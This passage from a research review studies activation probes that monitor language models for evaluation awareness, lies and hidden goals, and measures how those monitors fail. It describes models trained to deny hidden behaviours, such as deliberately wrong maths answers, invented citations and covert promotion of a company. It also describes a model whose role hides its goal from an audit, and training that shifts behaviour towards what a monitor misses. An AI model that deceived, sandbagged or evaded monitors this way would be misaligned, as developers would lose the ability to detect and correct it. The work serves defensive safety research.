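A looser grading instruction flagged 57% to 67% of the generations from the Olmo models' later checkpoints, where the strict one had flagged 3% to 6%. Most of the additional cases were thoughts about sticking to a persona or following the assigned role. When Heidari and colleagues read 80 such cases from four models, only four mentioned a test. So the looser instruction also counted cases where the model took the scenario as role-play. Someone who wants to know when a model's behaviour stops being representative might care about both kinds of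 case, but taking a scenario as role-play is different from taking it as a test.

### Prompts that only look like tests

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) checks most directly whether these probes respond to format. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages of matched length, then had another model rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

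Devbunova then trained a second probe on examples in which layout no longer gave away the answer:

| Share classified as a test | Trained on the usual contrast | Trained with layout balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Balancing the training data may not fix the problem, because the labels record where a prompt came from, not how the model interpreted it. A user's multiple-choice question looks exactly like a test. If the model took it for one, the original probe was right about the model's view and the balanced probe was wrong. Conversely, the model may not have recognised the conversational test items as tests, since they are just the opening turns of conversations from a dataset for reasoning about dialogue. The balanced probe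 was also trained on all four kinds of prompt, so it may have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from.

Nayan and colleagues conclude more hopefully, from a different rewriting experiment, that the model's internal representation of being tested survives rewording. When they reworded the SAD prompts, one Gemma model's accuracy at telling tests from real use fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But vocabulary alone nearly separates SAD's test prompts from its real-use prompts, and a rewording that preserves meaning also preserves the topic, so the probe could have kept its score by recognising what the prompts were about.

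### A model that marks its own suspicion

Only Donnelly and colleagues had a label for what the model itself believed in each case, which was the section sign (§) in its answers. They taught Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign when it thought it was being tested by training it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about an invented company whose models do this. At first the model also reasoned at length about tests and the sign, so they used another model to edit those passages out and then trained Qwen to prefer the edited reasoning. After that, it rarely mentioned tests in its reasoning but still produced the sign.

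The sign seems to reflect a belief about the model's own situation. It normally appeared in nearly all answers to MMLU questions, but in only 0.1% of answers to the same questions when the system prompt said the model was not being evaluated. When the prompt said instead that an enterprise customer was using the model, the sign still appeared in 98.3% of answers. This is consistent with such a belief, since a customer can also run a test.

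However, on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of cases even when the system prompt told the model that it was under evaluation. These tasks look quite unlike the material the model was trained on, so a missing sign there is weak evidence of what the model believed.

Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes, all fitted to the original model so that none could have learned what the sign means. Four came from contrasting statements, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used and the pair from Anthropic's system card. The other six came from passages in which the original model had or hadn't remarked on a test. Each probe had to predict, within each of four sets of prompts, which prompts would lead to a sign. The table gives the AUROC for the probe from the 16 pairs and for the best of the ten, read at two neighbouring places.

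| Prompts | 16 pairs, just before the reasoning | 16 pairs, start of the reasoning | Best probe, just before the reasoning | Best probe, start of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.566 | 0.794 | 0.640 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.931 | 0.427 | 0.850 | 0.929 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.448 | 0.527 | 0.578 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.466 | 0.661 | 0.609 |

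The best median, 0.661, corresponds to recall of about 4% at 1% false alarms under the idealised assumptions used earlier. The four directions from contrasting statements had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, about what guessing would give.

The probe's score of 0.931 on BBH is an artifact of that benchmark. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The score also drops to 0.427 when the probe reads from the start of the reasoning. Testing only on BBH, and only at the position that gave 0.931, would have made the probe look excellent.

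The 16 pairs do badly here after separating tests from ordinary use in six other models, but the two studies made different comparisons. Heidari and colleagues compared prompts from different collections, which also differ in topic and style. Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts within a collection, where such differences are mostly absent. This is closer to what a monitor has to do to detect whether a model suspects anything in the current conversation.

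### Several views of a test, or one bad measurement

Most of the high scores came from probes mistakenly learning a format, and it is hard to tell whether the rest mean anything because the labels were based on each prompt's source. Neither problem explains why the probes failed to predict the section sign. One possible cause is that Donnelly and colleagues fitted their probes before the additional training, which may have rotated the relevant directions. Training a probe on the finished model to predict the sign would test whether the activations contain the necessary information. They probably contain at least some of it, because another method, which estimates the words an activation would lead the model to say, did slightly better than the probes, with a median of 0.717.

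The model may also have more than one representation of being tested. On prompts that the original model described as looking like a test question, the retrained model produced the sign 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% on other prompts. On prompts where the original model mentioned that someone might be evaluating it, the sign appeared only 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% on other prompts. If both remarks reflected the same representation, the sign should be more frequent in both cases. But the retrained model may have learned a narrower rule than its trainers intended, because the tests in its later training were nearly all benchmarks.

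When Donnelly and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards the test side of the direction from the 16 pairs, the sign appeared in 40.8% of answers to HarmBench, up from 5.0%. This suggests that the direction can produce the verdict that the model is in a test, even though reading along it hardly predicts that verdict. That would make sense if something else usually produces the verdict.

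Noël's directions give the only measurement of how far apart such representations might be. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were nearly identical (cosine 0.9995), while directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.375. In the idealised setting used earlier, a probe fitted to one wording would catch about 20% of cases under another at a 1% false alarm rate, instead of 95%. About 27% of the variance was common to all the wordings, which could be a shared representation of being tested, or just of being told something about the conversation.

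None of this separates a change of mode from a change of wording. An experimenter could do so by telling a model that it faces a benchmark, an audit or a simulation, using several phrasings of each. The experimenter would then train a probe on one phrasing and check whether it loses more recall when the description changes than when only the phrasing does. Until someone runs this test, a single pair of sentences like the one in Anthropic's system card is a poor basis for concluding that a model suspects nothing.

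## Whether wider training closes the gaps, and at what price

Most of the probes that failed on new examples had been trained on one collection, one format or a few pairs of sentences, so the natural remedy is to train on more of each. Small changes to the training data have helped. Adding four styles to Kumar's training data made the probe better at detecting lies in four other styles, and Natarajan and colleagues usually got better results from a probe matched to the kind of deception it had to detect. Two 2026 studies tested probes on a harder case, models trained to hide a goal, and got very different results.

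### Probes that missed hidden goals

For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each has one of seven hidden behaviours and denies it when asked. One assumes that every user is a woman, another answers maths questions wrongly if they are in English, and a third makes up citations when the subject is AI safety.

A denial is a lie only if the model believes it has the behaviour, and training can produce a habit without that belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only answers whose written reasoning showed the belief. They also looked for the belief on tasks outside the training material, such as translating a sentence about the user's day into French, which can require choosing a gender. On these tasks, the models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time for the older Qwen version and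 78% for the newer one.

The table shows median results for lies that a model was prompted to tell and for the trained denials. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that a detector does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained denials | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
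| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the trained denials equally well, but the first one's threshold, which was set on ordinary requests, barely beat chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. The second probe's balanced accuracy was 0.65. If both probes flagged 1% of honest answers, as intended, the first caught about 5% of the trained denials and the second about 31%.

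The probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model, the first probe still did badly, so it seems unsuited to this sort of lie. The second had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the secret in had changed something the probe relied on. Using Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training sets didn't help the first probe, whose median balanced accuracy across the models in the study fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

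Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold for the original deception probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Correcting it lowered the probe's recall at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained denials, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the reasoning. They conclude that lie detectors might become one of several useful tools for auditing a model, but they think current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They suggest several improvements, including training on a varied collection of deceptive models and reading more than one layer.

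### A training set of 163,016 transcripts

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same hidden behaviours. They tried to detect knowing falsehoods, statements a model makes while believing them false, but not intentions or misleading truths. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in format or subject. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Others come from deception games, from conversations in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably, and from assistants that misreport their tools' results.

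In nearly all of these transcripts, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such falsehoods contextual. The labels for contextual falsehoods don't depend on the model, so researchers can use the same transcripts for any competent model without first establishing what it believes. To label an introspective falsehood, such as a denial of a hidden goal, they do need to know what the model believes. Training on contextual falsehoods therefore avoids the labelling problem that makes deception harder to monitor than plague, but it is useful only if the probe also works on introspective falsehoods.

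The probes ranged from linear ones that read a single token to the axial probe, a small transformer with about seven million parameters that reads six layers across the whole last exchange. To score a statement, the researchers usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer as "Yes." in one version and "No." in another, and subtract one score from the other. The conversation's topic and style are the same in both versions, so much of their effect on the score cancels out.

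Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC for all four types of probe on all three of the largest models, in a test of whether an AI agent was working on something its user hadn't asked for. Ten of the twelve gains were 0.01 or less, but AUROC hadn't clearly levelled off. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) likewise found that larger training sets narrowed the gap between familiar and held-out data.

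The number of families made little difference. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Variety may still matter, because the researchers built the examples in 19 of the families by adding a follow-up question, and the agent test also adds one. Even half the families may therefore have covered what this test required.

### From falsehoods in the text to falsehoods only the model could know

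Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three kinds of introspective falsehood. For the first, they asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept those it always answered the same way. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched and argued for the new answer without mentioning the hint, they counted the reply as deceptive. On all but the smallest models, the axial probe almost always scored these replies higher than honest ones. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms on the training material, it caught 53% to 97% of them across models and flagged at most 7% of honest replies. The two simpler types of probe caught no more than 42%. Some replies counted as deceptive may have been sincere, because the hint could have changed the model's belief about the right answer.

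The second kind consisted of answers to politically sensitive questions about China. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, another language model had labelled the answers from their text, so the probes might have detected the wording of official positions as well as dishonesty.

Hidden goals are a stricter test, because a model can use the same words for a true denial and a false one. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven models from Cooney and colleagues and trained an eighth, which promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs. They compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

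| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Recall at 2% false alarms | AUROC with an example in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 1.000 |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.935 | 50% | 0.977 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.806 | 48% | 0.927 |
| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.913 | 42% | 0.987 |
| Makes up citations on AI safety | 0.913 | 37% | 0.988 |
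| Assumes the user is a man | 0.830 | 25% | 0.876 |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.904 | 17% | 0.959 |
| Answers English maths questions wrongly | 0.626 | 5% | 0.927 |

These figures are for the axial probe, which had a median AUROC of about 0.91 but a median recall of only 40%. The self-promoting model shows how far the two measures can diverge. The probe also had little advantage over a much simpler method. Measuring how strongly the model leaned towards "No" when asked whether it had responded truthfully gave the same median AUROC to two decimal places.

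The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven shared behaviours when tested against honest answers to other questions, a comparison closer to the earlier test, in which Cooney and colleagues' best probe had a median of 0.75. The training data doesn't explain all of this difference, because single-layer linear probes trained on the same data had medians of only 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The more powerful probe accounts for about half of the improvement when compared with the linear probe at the best layer, and all of it when compared with the one at the worst layer. The rest could come from the data, the questions or the way of reading the answer, whose effects Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't separate.

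The maths model's denials were hard to detect until the researchers put a maths question and the model's own answer earlier in the conversation, which raised AUROC from 63% to 93%. They take this as a sign that the model did not fully believe it underperforms until it saw an example. Its reasoning also tends to mention having been trained to underperform, whereas other models state what they do or know.

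A less flattering explanation is that the probe detected a contradiction in the conversation. A denial that follows a deliberately wrong answer conflicts with that answer, so it resembles the contextual falsehoods on which the probe was trained. The comparison also changed, because the conversations with lies contained an example of this model's misbehaviour, while those with honest denials contained answers from other subjects. The probe may therefore have responded partly to traces of the earlier wrong answer. Putting the same wrong answer before an honest denial of some other goal would test this.

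### One denial in two roles

Hollinsworth and colleagues built the Bird Labs model so that the same denial would be a lie in one role and arguably true in another. One line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or free-tier customer. When enterprise customers ask about graphics processors, the model steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, and it denies having a hidden goal. For free-tier customers, training kept its answers close to the original model's.

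The two roles were almost perfectly distinct. On questions about graphics processors, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free users. A password that made it reveal the goal worked 99 times out of 100 in the enterprise role and once in the free-user role. In both roles, the model denied having the goal when interrogated.

In the enterprise role, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate, but in the free role it caught 2%, with an AUROC of 0.745. The model's parameters were the same in both roles, and the questions were about the same goal.

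Whether the 2% is a failure depends on what the probe is meant to detect. If the developer wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal in any role, the probe missed it. But a probe for knowing falsehoods shouldn't flag the denials if the model, in its free-tier role, doesn't believe it has the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues lean towards this reading, and the password results fit it. The AUROC of 0.745 shows that the probe's scores still partly separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from the model's honest denials, though this could reflect only a difference in topic.

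The case resembles Perry's shopper. "You have a hidden goal" might be about the model in all its roles or only about the assistant serving this customer. A model could represent what it does for enterprise customers without representing it as its own behavior. To find out, one could ask the model, in its free role, what it would recommend to an enterprise customer, and probe its answer. If it has that information in its free role, the two roles are close to two modes of presentation of one fact. Otherwise, there is no second representation that the probe could miss.

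Either way, a developer who audits such a model before release while addressing it as a free user would get the answer that it has no hidden goal, and even an excellent lie detector would classify that answer as honest. More examples of lies wouldn't help, because the role would still be missing.

### How well one kind of example covers another

Probes for some concepts need more varied training data than probes for others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply does what the user asked. For each concept, language models wrote four to six kinds of training conversations, such as medical notes or dialogues about a moral dilemma.

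When a probe trained and was tested on a single kind, it took only about 7 to 11 examples to get half of the possible improvement, whichever the concept. What differed was how well one kind could stand in for the others:

| Concept | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | Mixed examples needed to match one of the right kind | Share of the improvement that remains if the right kind is left out |
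|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | About 1 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | About 2 | 90% |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | About 5 | About two-thirds |

The order was the same with real conversations, but transfer was weaker, at 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. So a developer could leave one kind of high-stakes situation out of training with little effect, but leaving out any kind of instruction would create a gap in what the monitor detects.

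A developer can estimate the middle column from the first. If there are K kinds and the transfer AUROC is T, Checkervarty's rule of thumb is

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where R is the number of mixed examples that match one of the right kind. With perfect transfer, R is 1. If transfer is no better than guessing, T is 0.5 and R is K, so each kind needs its own full set. For instructions, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 3, whereas the measured value was about 5. It was within a factor of two in most cases.

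The kinds in this study differ in subject, format and the sort of mistake involved, so comparing them doesn't isolate a change of mode. But the method would work for modes too. A developer could treat the Latin name, the common name and a historical description of the plague bacterium as three kinds, train a monitor on each and test it on the other two. This requires only a list of descriptions, not knowledge of real traffic, but it doesn't test the monitor on descriptions missing from the list.

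Sometimes a developer knows of a presentation but has very few examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of an equal handful, raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by about nine points for spam and three for dishonest answers. For spam, doubling the number of positive examples with text written by a language model helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. When generated text increased the number ten or twenty times, performance fell, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of that text. A developer can therefore narrow a known gap with fairly little data, but generated examples soon stop adding variety.

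### Long inputs and uncertain cases

Google's probes for cyberattack requests show what a developer with far more resources can repair. Kramár and colleagues trained them mostly on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of input that differed from the training data, including dangerous requests buried in up to a million tokens of code. The table shows the share of dangerous prompts each classifier missed and, in the last column, the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

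| Classifier | Long prompts missed | Multi-turn conversations missed | Disguised requests missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
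| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The failure on long prompts comes from the averaging described near the beginning, not from modes of presentation. Averaging gives a 100-token request among 900,000 tokens one nine-thousandth of the weight. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still put too much weight on harmless code. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times as much compute. Scoring each stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest score worked nearly as well without any long prompts in training. However, keeping the highest score gives longer texts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant caught all the dangerous long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

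The other two shifts were harder to handle. The training data included multi-turn conversations that gradually become malicious, yet the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected still missed about a quarter of new ones. It also missed more than two-fifths of disguised requests, almost as many as the ordinary attention probe did. Training on a kind of example therefore doesn't guarantee good recall on it, and a better way of combining tokens helps only if the dangerous tokens already score high.

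Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The system flags prompts with a clearly high probe score, leaves those with a clearly low score unflagged, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already paired cheap probes with expensive monitors in this way. When the system sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. It could match and slightly beat the language model at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and most overlap.

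A combined system can catch a presentation that the probe misses only if the probe's score is uncertain enough to send the text to the language model. In the idealised setting used earlier, suppose the probe sends the highest-scoring 8% of harmless texts to the language model. Texts with a presentation at 60 degrees to the one used in training would then reach the language model 72% of the time, whereas a probe working alone would catch 37% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. At 84 degrees, only 16% would reach the language model. Deferring uncertain cases therefore works well when a presentation partly overlaps with the training one, but does little when the probe scores it like harmless text.

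### Dividing the false alarms

A developer can run a separate probe for each presentation, instead of one probe for all of them, and raise an alarm when any probe fires. False alarms then add up, as with the ten monitors considered earlier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the standard precaution, which is to limit each of the k detectors to a false-alarm rate of α/k. This keeps the overall rate at or below α, however the detectors' errors are related.

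Suppose that the developer can tolerate false alarms on 0.1% of harmless texts. Five probes then get 0.02% each, and the threshold for each rises from 3.09 to 3.54 standard deviations above the harmless average. If a dangerous text shifts the score by 4 standard deviations, recall falls from Φ(4 − 3.09), or about 82%, to Φ(4 − 3.54), or about 68%. A stronger signal makes the division much cheaper:

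| Probes sharing the 0.1% | False-positive rate for each | Recall, signal of 4 standard deviations | Recall, signal of 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 82% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 68% | 93% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 54% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 40% | 77% |

Whether to use five probes instead of one depends on what the single probe misses. Suppose that 90% of dangerous texts use one presentation and the other 10% use four more, each at 60 degrees to the first. A single probe fitted to the common presentation catches 82% of those texts but only 14% of the others, for an average of about 75%. Five probes catch about 68% of the texts in each presentation, which lowers average recall by seven points but raises the lowest recall from 14%.

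The developer could also train one linear probe on all the presentations together. If k presentations each shift the activations by the same amount, and any two of the shifts have a cosine of c, the best compromise direction has a cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k) with each of them. A presentation that was not in the training set but lies at the same angle to all the others has a cosine of c divided by that number. With c = 0.5, a signal of 4 standard deviations and the full 0.1% of false alarms, this gives:

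| Presentations in training | Recall on each of them | Recall on a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 31% |
| 20 | 42% | 37% |
| No limit | 40% | 40% |

Wider training closes the gap between familiar and new presentations here, but partly by making the probe worse at the familiar ones. Its catch rate on new presentations also levels off at 40%, because a single direction can use only what the presentations have in common. Five separate probes would catch 68% on the presentations in training, compared with 50% for a single probe trained on all five. On a new presentation, the separate probes would catch at most 31%, and probably less, since they would tend to catch the same texts. If the shifts were less than about 43 degrees apart, the single probe would do better on both familiar and new presentations.

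A probe that isn't limited to one direction can avoid part of this trade-off. That may be why the axial probe did so much better than the linear ones when models followed a misleading hint, although Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't measure the angles that would confirm it. The axial probe has a few million parameters, which is still tiny compared with the models it monitors.

### Average and worst-case recall

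As with the plague monitor earlier, average recall depends on the mix of presentations. If ten presentations are equally common and a monitor catches 95% of cases for nine of them and 5% for the tenth, its average recall is (9 × 95% + 5%)/10 = 86%. If all the dangerous behaviour uses the tenth presentation, its average recall is 5%.

For ordinary traffic, the average may be the right figure, because nothing pushes behaviour towards the tenth presentation. But models under pressure from a monitor have sometimes kept a behaviour while the monitor's score for it fell, which *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) calls evasion. How often each presentation occurs then depends on the monitor itself.

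If training removes whatever the monitor flags and leaves the rest, average recall can fall quickly. In a simple calculation, one round of training shrinks the nine well-covered presentations to 5% of their former frequency, while the tenth keeps 95% of its own. The tenth then makes up 68% of the remaining dangerous behaviour, and the monitor's average recall on what remains is 34%. After a second round, the tenth makes up 98%, and average recall is 7%. The monitor's recall on each presentation hasn't changed. The model doesn't need to know about the monitor or intend to avoid it, because selection alone moves the average towards the lowest recall. A developer who trains against a monitor, or whose users can learn what it misses, should therefore look at worst-case recall.

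Published averages can hide much weaker detection in particular cases. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.6% but missed 42.5% of disguised requests. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. Across the eight models with hidden goals, the axial probe's median recall was 40% and its lowest was 5%. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any model against their detectors and regard doing so as an important next step.

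The worst-case recall, 5%, is also the figure most sensitive to doubtful labels. It comes from the maths model. If that model didn't believe it had the habit it denied, its denials were not knowing falsehoods and the probe was right not to flag them. Excluding the model would more than triple the worst-case recall, to 17%, but would change an average over the eight models by only a few points.

Testing more presentations also gives chance a larger effect on the lowest measured recall. If a monitor catches 90% of examples in every presentation and a developer tests ten presentations with 100 examples each, the lowest measured recall will typically be around 85%. Retesting the lowest-scoring presentation on new examples corrects for this, but there is no similar correction for presentations that nobody thought to test.
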